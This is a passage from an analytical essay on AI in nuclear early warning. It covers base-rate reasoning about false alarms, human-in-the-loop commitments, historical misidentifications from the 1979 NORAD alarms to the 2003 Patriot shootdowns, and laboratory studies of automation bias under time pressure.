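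Some of the disagreement is over what "left of launch" means. CSIS's *Left of Launch* uses it for AI applications far removed from any launch decision, such as logistics, maintenance, modeling and intelligence work. A prediction of an enemy launch puts pressure on a president in a way that better maintenance schedules do not, because it can help stop the missile only if somebody acts before the launch confirms it. If the prediction is wrong, a cyberattack might do limited damage, but an air strike on a nuclear base would start the war it was supposed to prevent.

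Forecasts can also calm people down. A reliable estimate that the chance of an attack is only 2 percent could stop a nervous government from attacking. Leaders can also feel hurried without software, as in 1962, when McNamara believed that any air strike had to come before the Soviet missiles were ready. These are good objections to the argument, provided that leaders see the low estimates as well as the high ones. A system that sends an alert only when the estimate crosses a threshold, as VanHerck's tools did, will mostly deliver alarming news. A daily report that included the low estimates would help leaders judge how seriously to take a high one.

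### A percentage hides the base rate

The base rate is how likely an event is before any warning is taken into account. Suppose that each time a warning system examines its data, the chance that an attack is under way is 1 in 1,000. The system detects 99 percent of real attacks and raises a false alarm 1 percent of the time when there is no attack. Only about 9 percent of its alarms would be real, though many people would take an alarm to be 99 percent certain.

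Over 100,000 occasions there would be 100 attacks, and the system would catch 99 of them. It would also raise a false alarm on 999 of the 99,900 occasions without an attack. Of the 1,098 alarms, 99 would be real, or about 9 percent. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

P(attack given alarm) = (0.99 × 0.001) / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09

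An alarm like this still matters because it raises the estimated chance of an attack about ninetyfold, but ten out of eleven such alarms are false. A second sensor with the same accuracy helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first one's, as the table shows for several base rates.

| Chance of attack before any alarm | After one alarm | After a second, independent alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 49% |
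| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 99% |
| 1 in 20 | 84% | 99.8% |

The American requirement for two kinds of sensor rests on this arithmetic. Software that merges satellite and radar data into a single score could weaken the protection without anyone noticing. If a software error affects how it reads both sensors, officers may mistake one alarm for two and put the chance of a real attack at 91 percent when it should be 9 percent.

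Forecasts and warnings can reinforce each other in a similar way. Suppose a forecasting program puts the chance of an attack at 1 in 20 when it is really 1 in 1,000. If the warning system then raises an alarm, an officer who reasons correctly from that forecast will put the chance of an attack at 84 percent instead of 9 percent.

Supporters have a strong answer to part of this argument. A program can apply Bayes' rule more reliably than a tired officer can, and its designers could make it display "9 percent" instead of "99 percent accurate". AI could also reduce the number of false alarms. Agahi describes proposals for software that would compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or spot the odd readings of a faulty sensor. If such tools cut false alarms from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, and the base rate were 1 in 1,000, an alarm would be right about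 half the time. That would be a big improvement, but a president still couldn't tell from the alarm alone whether an attack was real.

The weak point is the base rate, which nobody knows for nuclear attack. As the table shows, raising it from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 changes an identical alarm from almost certainly false to as likely to be true as false. The false alarm rate is also uncertain because of the gap between peacetime and crisis data, which worries Messmer. A program with 1 percent false alarms in quiet months might have 5 percent in a crisis, when more aircraft and missiles are moving. With a base rate of 1 in 20, its alarms would then be right 51 percent of the time instead of 84 percent. The Defense Innovation Unit's request for a confidence score on every alert is therefore harder to meet than it sounds. Engineers can measure how well the software recognizes a rocket, but they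 cannot measure in the same way how likely the rocket is to be part of an attack.

### Blame falls unevenly

Officials have a reason to pass on a machine's warning even when they doubt it. An official who ignores a correct warning may lose a city and will have to explain the decision with the machine's alert on record, whereas heeding a false warning may only mean waking generals and sending bombers into the air unnecessarily.

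Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet duty officer, faced this choice in September 1983, when a satellite system reported American missiles and he declined to report them as a confirmed attack. Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* quotes him telling the BBC 30 years later that "nobody would have said a word against it" if he had sent the report up the chain. This is one man's recollection, and he acted against the incentive it describes. But it is believable that officers have an incentive to pass such reports on, and a military cannot count on having someone on duty who will resist it.

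In the base-rate example, the alarm is right 9 percent of the time, so there are about ten false alarms for every real one. An officer who expects more than ten times as much blame for missing an attack as for raising a false alarm is better off passing the alarm on. This may also be right for the country, since the president ought to hear about a 9 percent chance of attack. It becomes harmful if officers pass on the alarm without saying how doubtful it is. If five officers each forward it because forwarding is safe, the president may mistake their agreement for five separate judgments.

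The incentive is weaker for national leaders, because a president who launched nuclear weapons on a false warning would cause a catastrophe. Uneven blame therefore explains precautions and early reports much better than it explains a launch. Leaders can also suffer for believing bad intelligence. Critics still fault George W. Bush's administration for the Iraq war, before which it had made claims about weapons that turned out not to exist.

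Software could even protect a cautious official. If the program logged a 9 percent chance of attack, an officer who waited for radar would have a written defense that Petrov lacked. Whether that defense worked would depend on the investigators, who after a real attack might see only that the computer had raised the alarm and somebody had decided to wait.

### Precautions that seem to confirm the forecast

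A government that expects an attack usually takes precautions, such as moving bombers to other airfields, sending submarines to sea or calling up reserves. VanHerck listed repositioning forces and raising readiness among the benefits of earlier warning. The opponent sees these moves but not the forecast behind them. It may respond by moving its own missiles out of their bases, which the forecasting software would then record as a new sign of an attack.

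A calculation shows how far this could mislead people. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the opponent is planning an attack, and that an opponent planning one is ten times as likely to disperse its missiles as one that is not. If the missiles disperse, the estimated chance of an attack plan rises to about 34 percent, above the 30 percent threshold in the example of striking first. But if the opponent has just watched American bombers disperse, it would probably move its missiles whatever it was planning. The movement might then be only 1.2 times as likely under an attack plan, so the estimate should rise to only about 6 percent. Software that does not account for the American bombers will still report 34 percent, and software that gives them too little weight will also report a figure that is too high.

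The usual historical example of this danger is the Soviet VRYAN program, which looked for signs of a Western first strike in the early 1980s. The worry about AI is also several years old. A World Economic Forum article (2018) about research at RAND, an American research organization, describes the danger that a system able to see everything might make an adversary believe itself vulnerable to a disarming first strike. The adversary would then scramble to restore the balance by any means it could find.

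Al Bayan's summary suggests that some Chinese researchers now think this way. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told The New York Times that these researchers think Washington might become able to strike as soon as it detected any movement of China's missiles. If Beijing believed that, it would see moving the missiles to safety as dangerous and would have to choose between leaving them exposed and using them early. Chinese experts also see a danger on their own side. A 2026 study from two Chinese military institutes warned that algorithms could amplify false or misleading data in a crisis and push commanders into disastrous decisions.

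Precautions are sometimes justified, because they make a surprise attack less likely to succeed, which may deter it. A government that did nothing for fear of looking aggressive could be caught with its bombers on the ground. Engineers can give the software information about their own side's movements, as VanHerck's staff did when they included the positions and readiness of American forces. But the program also has to estimate how the opponent interprets those movements, and forecasts are weakest on intentions. Direct contact between governments would help more, since a call explaining that the bombers are taking part in an exercise may prevent the cycle. The call takes time and the other side may not believe it, so it works best early in a crisis.

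### What a human in the loop can and cannot do

Many officials answer such worries by promising that a person will always make the nuclear decision. Sceptics about the danger say this promise is easy to keep. The article in AI Frontiers argues that no government is likely to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, because there are no data from nuclear wars to train it on, an enemy could manipulate its inputs, and political leaders trust their own judgment too much to give up the most important decision of their lives. The article also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. Public requests might not reveal a secret program, but the absence is consistent with China's political system, which puts great weight on the leader's personal control.

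A leader might still hand a launch decision to a computer to make a threat more credible. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz point out in War on the Rocks that the leader could then no longer back down. They tested the idea on more than 100 British members of Parliament and over 1,000 members of the public, using a scenario in which Russia attacks Estonia and threatens NATO. According to Fakti's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing*, the automated threat made the public about 13 percent more likely to believe that Russia would use nuclear weapons, and made the politicians about 9 percent more likely to support abandoning Estonia's defense. Most people did not change their minds, and because the scenario was hypothetical, the experiment cannot show what a government would do under a real threat. Delegation might therefore bring some advantage, but leaders would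 have to weigh it against the danger of a malfunction.

Governments have committed to human control several times. In its 2022 nuclear review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Section 1638 of the American defense authorization act for 2025 calls for a human in the loop. After President Trump met Xi in September 2026, the Chinese account affirmed that AI must stay under human control, while the American account announced a dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that these new arrangements have no means of enforcement or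 verification.

Scharre and Depp call the 2024 agreement a valuable first step. The agreement covers only two of the nine nuclear-armed states, and Messmer suggests that the others could join it or make their own declarations. Kimball, in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient, because governments have not agreed on definitions or on a way to hold one another to account.

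The narrow wording of the promises is partly deliberate. Chris McGuire, a former American official, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that a US commission on AI recommended in 2021 restricting the use of AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons, not throughout NC3. He expects AI to be hugely beneficial for early warning and detection. The narrower restriction makes sense if the danger is a machine that launches missiles, but most of the mechanisms critics describe begin earlier, in warnings and forecasts that it does not cover.

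The rule gives little protection against the deadline a forecast sets, because the president who reads "35 percent this week" is the human in the loop. AI Frontiers replies that leaders would not blindly follow a machine against their own judgment. They probably wouldn't, but a forecast can change a leader's judgment so that no disagreement arises. Kimball describes a related problem, in which an algorithm gives commanders under pressure a menu of responses that leaves out the more creative ones.

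People can do more about a hidden base rate. An officer who knows how rare attacks are can wait for a second sensor, if there is time and automation bias does not prevent it. But the rule does not require anyone to know the base rate or to have time to wait. It may also make uneven blame worse, because it identifies who will be held responsible for ignoring the machine.

The promises cover decisions to use nuclear weapons, so they mostly don't apply to precautions such as dispersing bombers or launching a cyberattack on a missile base. Two governments could follow the 2024 agreement exactly, with a person approving every move, and still alarm each other with each step.

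An incident during the war with Iran in spring 2026 shows that human review can catch an AI error, but sometimes late. Lillis and Cohen, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026), reported for CNN that American forces had prepared to act against a Chinese ship supposedly carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. An analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo, according to the Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, and the analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. Officials who read the report treated it as ordinary intelligence. Others looked more closely and stopped the operation when aircraft were already in the air. The account rests on anonymous sources and does not involve a decision about using nuclear weapons, but it describes a case in which people were involved from the analyst onward and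 still passed the mistake along for some time.

In the journalist Joshua Keating's *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (2026), Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs a wargaming program at Stanford, says that bad intelligence officers have always left out the uncertainty in their sources. She adds that AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of where the data came from. Requiring someone to approve the result does not restore that information.

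Critics have proposed rules that would cover earlier stages of the decision. Kimball wants regular reports on the use of AI in nuclear operations, independent audits and automatic "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for every nuclear-armed country to conduct new safety reviews that take AI into account. The Pentagon's 2022 wording might support such measures in the United States, since it covers informing the president as well as carrying out the president's order.

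A government could also require an analyst to write down an estimate of the threat before seeing the software's, so that the president received two separate judgments rather than the software's judgment and the analyst's approval of it. This would make checking take longer. In the illustrative attack with a 15-minute window, the leader does not have even two minutes for checking, but in a crisis that lasts six days, an hour spent on a separate estimate would use little of the available time.

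## Past false alarms and misidentifications involving automated systems

Officers have had to decide within minutes whether a computer's warning was real several times since the 1970s. Some of the official records are now public, and they show how long the officers had, what other evidence was available and whether anyone looked at it.

### The NORAD alarms of 1979 and 1980

On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD's command center in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, showed a mass Soviet missile attack. A test scenario had entered the live warning system, which automatically sent the alarm to other command centers. Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, explained the episode to President Carter in a top secret memo, which Odom (1979), a White House military aide, forwarded under the subject line *NORAD False Alarm*.

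According to Brown, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, saw within 60 seconds that something was wrong. The display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the early-warning satellites had detected no launches. Officers compared the evidence in a Threat Assessment Conference, an emergency call one level below the one that includes the president, and judged the alarm false less than six minutes after it began. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that ten fighters and the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard, had meanwhile taken off.

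Brown told Carter that the system had worked as designed. But according to a later National Security Archive release, NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway" eight minutes after screens showed 1,400 approaching missiles. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and Brown had a reason to reassure the president. The difference matters because officers in Blair's timetable notify the president between minutes 4 and 9. They might catch a six-minute error before making the call, but a longer one would probably reach the president.

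The best-known story about these alarms is less reliable. Robert Gates, a former White House aide, writes in his memoir that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. In Gates's account, Odom reported that other warning systems showed nothing one minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president. But Odom's notes from the time raise doubts about whether that call happened, and Brzezinski may have confused two alarms.

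The officers caught the mistake because they could consult the satellites and radars without going through the computer that had produced the false picture.

The alarms of June 1980 came from a fault in a NORAD computer, which the Pentagon blamed on a 46-cent chip. The computer regularly sent messages giving the number of missiles detected, normally "000". On June 3 it replaced some of the zeros with twos, so the messages showed first 2 and then 200 submarine-launched missiles. Strategic Air Command ordered bomber crews to their planes and had them start the engines, then called off further action because the sensors showed nothing unusual. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) reports that the error returned on June 6, while NORAD was running the computers to find its cause, and that some crews started their engines again. Time reports that Defense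 Secretary Harold Brown warned President Carter to expect more misleading indications from the automated parts of the system, but saw "no chance" that anyone would take an irretrievable step because of them.

Sensors can also misidentify objects. On October 3, 1979, a radar in Oregon registered an object from space as a missile launched by a submarine off the coast. Odom got the call at four in the morning and told Brzezinski that it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). A second sensor would have had to confirm or rule out the missile almost at once.

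Real launches prompted some conferences. Odom (1980) told Brzezinski in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that officers convened one in March 1980 because the possible path of a Soviet missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote after the November alarm that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and worried about complacency in handling them. Frequent alarms give officers practice in finding errors, but may also lead them to assume that the next alarm is also an error.

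Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, argues that the same faults could have had worse results if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time or if political tensions had been higher. A real launch might have seemed to confirm the false display, and officers expecting an attack might have sent up the bombers.

### Petrov's decision in 1983

On the night of September 26, 1983, Stanislav Petrov declined to confirm an attack after a satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. He later said that he didn't trust the new system and had reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, not five. Ground radars could not have detected missiles from the United States for several more minutes, so he had to report before radar could check the warning. Investigators later attributed the false alarm to sunlight reflected from high clouds.

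Petrov's first reason was a judgment about American strategy, which no satellite could have supplied. It was a good reason, but it might have led him to dismiss a real strike if the attack had been a small one on the Soviet leadership. He also could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might still have doubted the warning if he had reported an attack.

The account depends heavily on what Petrov told journalists years later, and historians have no public document about the incident as detailed as Brown's memo. It is decent evidence that a person can reject a high-confidence machine warning with only a few minutes to think. But it can't show how many other officers would have done the same, which researchers have since studied in an experiment modelled on his situation.

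### VRYAN and the fear of a first strike

The Soviet Union also had a slower warning tool, a computer program called VRYAN, a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". A main public source on it is a 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which advised the White House on intelligence.

According to the board, the program used about 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors, based on what Soviet analysts thought had been decisive in the Second World War. The program fixed American power at 100 and calculated Soviet power on the same scale. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 and dangerously inferior below 40. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45.

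The score measured relative strength, not the likelihood of an attack. It worked as a warning only if the United States would attack once it was far enough ahead, and better data on steel production or missile numbers would not show whether that assumption was true. A score falling toward 40 could also pressure leaders to act before it reached that level.

The KGB also told its officers abroad to look for signs of war preparations, such as lights on late in government offices or unusual drives to collect blood. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that his colleagues reported alarming signs because Moscow had asked for them, even though they did not believe in them. Their reports gave Moscow more reason to worry. James Johnson, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, says that biased data fed into VRYAN created a feedback loop,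 which heightened the Kremlin's fear that the United States was seeking first-strike superiority.

This mistake was harder to correct than NORAD's because an officer can check a missile track against a second radar, but a lit office window in London could mean either war planning or staff working late to meet a budget deadline. A better program might have given the window less weight, but it would still have relied on reports written to please Moscow.

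The advisory board concluded that in 1983 the United States may have "inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger", according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015). But this is an American judgment about Soviet fears. Soviet leaders had other reasons to be afraid, including new American missiles in Europe, and nobody has shown that a VRYAN score changed a particular decision.

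### The USS Vincennes

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system tracks aircraft by radar, displays them to the crew and guides missiles. According to *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 study by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Aegis correctly identified a civilian aircraft climbing after takeoff, but the crew, under extreme stress, reported a descending military plane. If that is right, the passengers would have been safer had the crew relied on Aegis's identification.

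The official investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports only part of this. The ship's data tapes recorded the airliner climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian transponder code. But in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types. Aegis had the right altitude and code, but it did not identify the plane as an airliner for the crew. An article from the Stanley Center claims instead that Aegis wrongly identified a fighter and the crew trusted it too much, which the investigation also contradicts.

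The mistaken identification began about three minutes after the airliner took off, when the ship's identification supervisor, using a separate instrument, read a military transponder code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The instrument checked for signals at a set distance, which the operator had to adjust by hand as the plane moved. He had left it set to the airport, which Iran's air force also used, and it had probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. After he announced an F-14, a sailor checked the flight schedule but did not find the airliner, partly because the room was dark, the time zones were confusing and the flight was late, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*.

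Captain Will Rogers learned of the aircraft about four minutes before he decided to fire. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats, one of its guns had jammed, and a sharp turn had made the ship heel over. Rogers had told his superior that he would fire at 20 miles unless the plane turned away, but he waited. When an officer called out that the plane might be a commercial aircraft, Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge the warning.

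When the plane was about 15 miles away, a crew member began reporting that it was descending, although it was above 11,000 feet and climbing. The officer advising Rogers on air defense passed the report on without checking the readout in front of him, and later said of his colleagues, "I had no reason to doubt them". Within 20 to 30 seconds of the first report of a descent, Rogers decided to fire.

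The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much that report mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought it might have been pivotal, while Crowe thought it unlikely to have settled the question. Both stressed how little time the captain had to decide, which Crist put at less than a minute. Crowe noted that the long range of the Aegis radar normally gives crews more time to react and gather data, but so close to an airfield it "could not lengthen the Captain's decision time". This also limits the case for AI, since a longer-range sensor can't detect a plane before it takes off.

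Going by the base rate, the aircraft was probably an airliner. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the region's air traffic center in one week that month, while Iran's air force had made its last confirmed attack on a ship in February. But Rogers also knew that F-14s had recently moved to the airport, that Iranian fighters had flown during a sea battle in April, and that intelligence reports had warned of an attack that weekend. After an Iraqi aircraft hit another American ship, the USS Stark, in 1987, the Navy had reminded captains that they did not have to be shot at before responding.

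The USS Sides, about 18 miles away, was tracking the same plane. Its captain judged that the plane was no threat, partly because of its course and its lack of military radar signals. Two of his crew recalled identifying it as a flight carrying Muslim pilgrims. The captain then turned his attention to another aircraft. The two ships therefore had the evidence needed to question the F-14 report, but nobody brought it together in time.

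Poor displays made this harder. The large screens that Rogers used could not show altitude in real time, so the crew had to compare numbers on smaller displays over several seconds to tell whether a plane was climbing. *Machine Failing*, an article on military software, describes how Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the company that built Aegis, had argued in the 1970s for an indicator of how fast altitude was changing. After the shootdown, Crowe recommended that the Navy consider displaying whether a plane was ascending or descending. This simple decision aid would probably have been more useful to Rogers than a faster computer.

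*Machine Failing* (2024) also describes a possible software cause. Aegis had changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131, and 4474 now belonged to an American aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who asked for the altitude of 4474 would have received the American aircraft's altitude instead of the airliner's. Fogarty's report found no mix-up over track 4131 on the data link between ships, but its timeline shows a crew member calling up 4474 when the American aircraft was 110 miles away. If this explanation is right, Aegis misled the crew even though it was tracking the airliner correctly.

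*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the Vincennes as an example of algorithm aversion. The term fits the outcome better than it fits how the officers reached it. They believed a misread instrument and what a colleague said, and did not check the number that would have corrected both. Their error did not come from thinking Aegis was unreliable.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

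Crews of the US Army's Patriot air defense system twice accepted a wrong classification during the invasion of Iraq. On March 23, 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, after the system had classified it as a missile homing in on the battery's radar. About a week later, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that had appeared as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. Between these two incidents, an American F-16 pilot destroyed a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to the plane. There were no casualties.

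The crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute to decide, according to a British inquiry quoted in *Machine Failing*. They also had much less information to check than the officers at NORAD or on the Vincennes. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the transponder system for telling friends from enemies had performed very poorly, a problem already seen in training exercises. Communication links were so weak that a battery could be "very much alone".

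The board also found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software and that the operating procedure was largely automatic. As Kahn and colleagues explain, Army guidance made automatic engagement the default, and in some of the incidents the human in the loop confirmed the wrong classification. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), operators had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills needed to follow everything else in the sky had atrophied.

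Trusting the software made sense for a heavy missile attack, when a crew that stopped to question each target might fire too late. In Iraq, however, Patriot units faced nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 4,100 for a missile, it would have produced ten false targets, more than the number of real ones. This calculation counts each sortie once, although several batteries may have seen the same plane.

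More training might not have been enough. *Machine Failing* argues that even experienced operators would have had too little time and information to overrule the classification. Testers had already found that Patriot might mistake aircraft for radar-homing missiles, but the Army neither corrected the problem nor covered it in training. According to Breaking Defense, the F/A-18 shootdown came after the Army had introduced safety measures meant to put people firmly in control. The board nevertheless recommended involving operators more, and changing the software, displays and training to make this possible.

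### Comparing the cases

| Case | Was the machine right? | Followed or overridden? | Time available | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, November 1979 | No | Overridden, after some precautions | Under 6 minutes to reject it, by Brown's account | Satellites and radars |
| NORAD, June 1980 | No | Overridden, after bomber crews started engines | Minutes | Satellites and radars |
| Petrov, 1983 | No | Overridden | A few minutes | Ground radar, but only later |
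| VRYAN, early 1980s | Its score rested on a false assumption | Fed existing fears; no known decision | Months or years | None that could settle American intentions |
| Vincennes, 1988 | Aegis had the right altitude and civilian code | Correct data overlooked | About 4 minutes, less than 1 for the final decision | The ship's own readouts and the USS Sides |
| Patriot, 2003 | No | Followed | About 1 minute for the Tornado | Poor transponders and weak links to other radars |

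Decision time alone does not explain the outcomes. NORAD's officers dismissed a false attack warning in about six minutes, while Rogers had about four and shot down an airliner. Their expectations probably mattered more. No Soviet-American crisis was under way in November 1979, whereas the Vincennes was already in a battle and had warnings of more attacks. But the cases also differ in equipment, training and the danger to the people deciding, and six cases are far too few to separate these causes.

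The selection of cases also distorts the comparison. The Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns became famous because people died, while a crew's correct decision to let an airliner pass doesn't prompt an inquiry. The nuclear alarms became famous because they were frightening. All of them ended safely, but a false alarm that led to nuclear war might have left few people to study it. These cases therefore don't show that nuclear officers are more careful than air defense crews.

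To measure how often people misuse a warning system, researchers would need a record of every alert, including those that led to no incident, showing whether the alert was right and what the crew did. Only a small part of this record is available for Patriot. Its crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, at least eight of them successfully, so following the machine was usually right when they fired. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18 percent of engagements, which matches two friendly-fire shootdowns in 11 engagements. These figures leave out the times when operators saw a wrong label and held their fire.

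Most of these systems followed fixed rules and would not count as AI today, and newer software may fail in less obvious ways. NORAD's false alarm was easy to reject because no sensor had detected an attack. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin note that current AI errors are often plausible but false outputs. If a program mistook a real rocket test for an attack, satellite and radar data would not contradict it.

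## Laboratory studies of reliance on automated advice under time pressure

In laboratory experiments, researchers know whether each piece of advice was right and how each participant responded to it, including the many times when nothing went wrong. The military cases lack such a complete record.

In the standard design, people do a task that has a correct answer, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase, with and without advice from software. The researchers deliberately make some of the advice wrong, then record how often people agree with the advice, how accurate they are and sometimes how long they take. To study time pressure, they also vary the deadline.

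Agreement with wrong advice is a poor measure of commission errors, because the person may have made the same mistake independently. It is better evidence of a commission error when a participant first answers correctly alone, then sees wrong advice and adopts it. Goddard and colleagues proposed this measure in a 2012 review of medical decision aids, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026).

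The resulting error rate depends heavily on what the switches are divided by. Suppose a radiologist reads 100 scans and the software is wrong on 10 of them. Working alone, the radiologist gets 8 of those 10 right, but then switches to the software's wrong answer on 2 of the 8. The error rate is 2 percent if the switches are divided by all 100 scans, but 25 percent if they are divided by the 8 scans where wrong advice could replace a right answer.

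To measure omission errors, researchers check whether people who have the software are more likely than people who don't to miss events that it fails to mention.

### The flight-simulation experiment

The best-known early experiment is in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999). Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the fullest figures for what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target on a screen. They also had to watch four gauges and press a button whenever a gauge went into the red or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. A gauge stayed in the red for only 10 seconds.

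Half the students had a computer aid that announced these events and gave instructions for handling them. Over eight flights with 100 events in total, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. The researchers had told the students that the aid was imperfect, but that the gauges and the map were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although they could have caught the mistakes by checking the gauges or the map. Nearly a quarter followed all six.

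Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) presented the results as a warning about cockpit design. But over all 100 events, the students with the aid did better, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68 for those without it. They got about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled properly, a little over 2 fewer on the events it missed, and nearly 4 fewer on the events where it gave wrong instructions. If those rates stayed the same, the aid would have improved overall performance as long as it mishandled fewer than about a fifth of all events.

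That sum counts every event equally. A wrong instruction in the simulator lost one point, but one wrong warning of a nuclear attack could do far more harm than a thousand correct warnings had prevented.

Skitka also tested whether a second person would help by comparing 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. Some were trained to verify every instruction, and some also learned about automation bias beforehand. Neither the training nor the second person significantly changed the number of omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. The second student in each pair also had to solve multiplication problems, so the experiment did not test two people who were only watching the screen, though officers in a warning center also have other work.

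Skitka points out that commission errors can happen in two ways. People may act without looking at the other evidence, or they may look at it and give it less weight than the computer's advice. An extra minute to decide could help someone who had no time to look at the radar, but it would do less for someone who had seen an empty radar screen and believed the computer anyway.

### Medical reviews and the problem with reliable aids

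Medicine has produced much of the later evidence. According to a review by Goddard and colleagues, most studies of clinical decision aids stress that the aids improve performance overall. Rosbach and colleagues report that the review also found that clinicians switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 6 to 11 percent of cases. They cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera as finding that wrong advice makes an incorrect clinical judgment 26 percent more likely. If that is a relative increase, a clinician who is wrong 20 percent of the time without advice would be wrong about 25 percent of the time with wrong advice.

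Some experiments have found much larger effects. In one by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion*, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. These effects look much worse than 6 to 11 percent of all cases partly because they cover only the cases with wrong suggestions.

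The researchers had also made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, and a good record can make people less watchful. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch an imperfect aid's errors when it has generally been reliable and when they are also juggling several tasks at the end of a shift. Steady accuracy gives people little reason to keep checking an aid, whereas visible rises and falls in accuracy repeatedly remind them that it can fail.

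The flight simulator results weakly support this. The more often students thought the aid gave wrong instructions, the fewer of them they tended to follow (a correlation of −0.44, although Skitka's text describes the relationship the other way round). Cause and effect are unclear because students who kept checking their gauges would also have noticed more of the aid's mistakes.

The paradox does not make an unreliable aid preferable. Suppose one program is wrong in 10 cases out of 100 and its users catch 7 of the mistakes, while another is wrong in only 1 and its users miss it. The second program still leads to one error instead of three. But its users' checking contributes nothing to that result, so a government that bought it would be depending on the software alone.

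Nuclear warning is an extreme case. After ten years without a false alarm, an officer has good reason to trust the system's alarms but has no evidence of how many real attacks it would miss.

### Does a deadline increase reliance?

Several experiments suggest that people rely more on automated aids under time pressure. According to Rosbach and colleagues, *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (2008), by Rice and colleagues, found this effect. *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009), by Rice, Keller and colleagues, reported the same pattern among people looking for targets in a simulated drone task. The extra reliance improved performance when the aid was highly reliable and harmed it when the aid was not.

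In earlier work described by Tunstall and Rice (2013) in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, time pressure improved performance by overcoming algorithm aversion. People with plenty of time tended to ignore a very reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. When a deadline pushed them to comply, they matched or beat it. This complicates the critics' argument, because deliberation can also give people time to talk themselves out of good advice.

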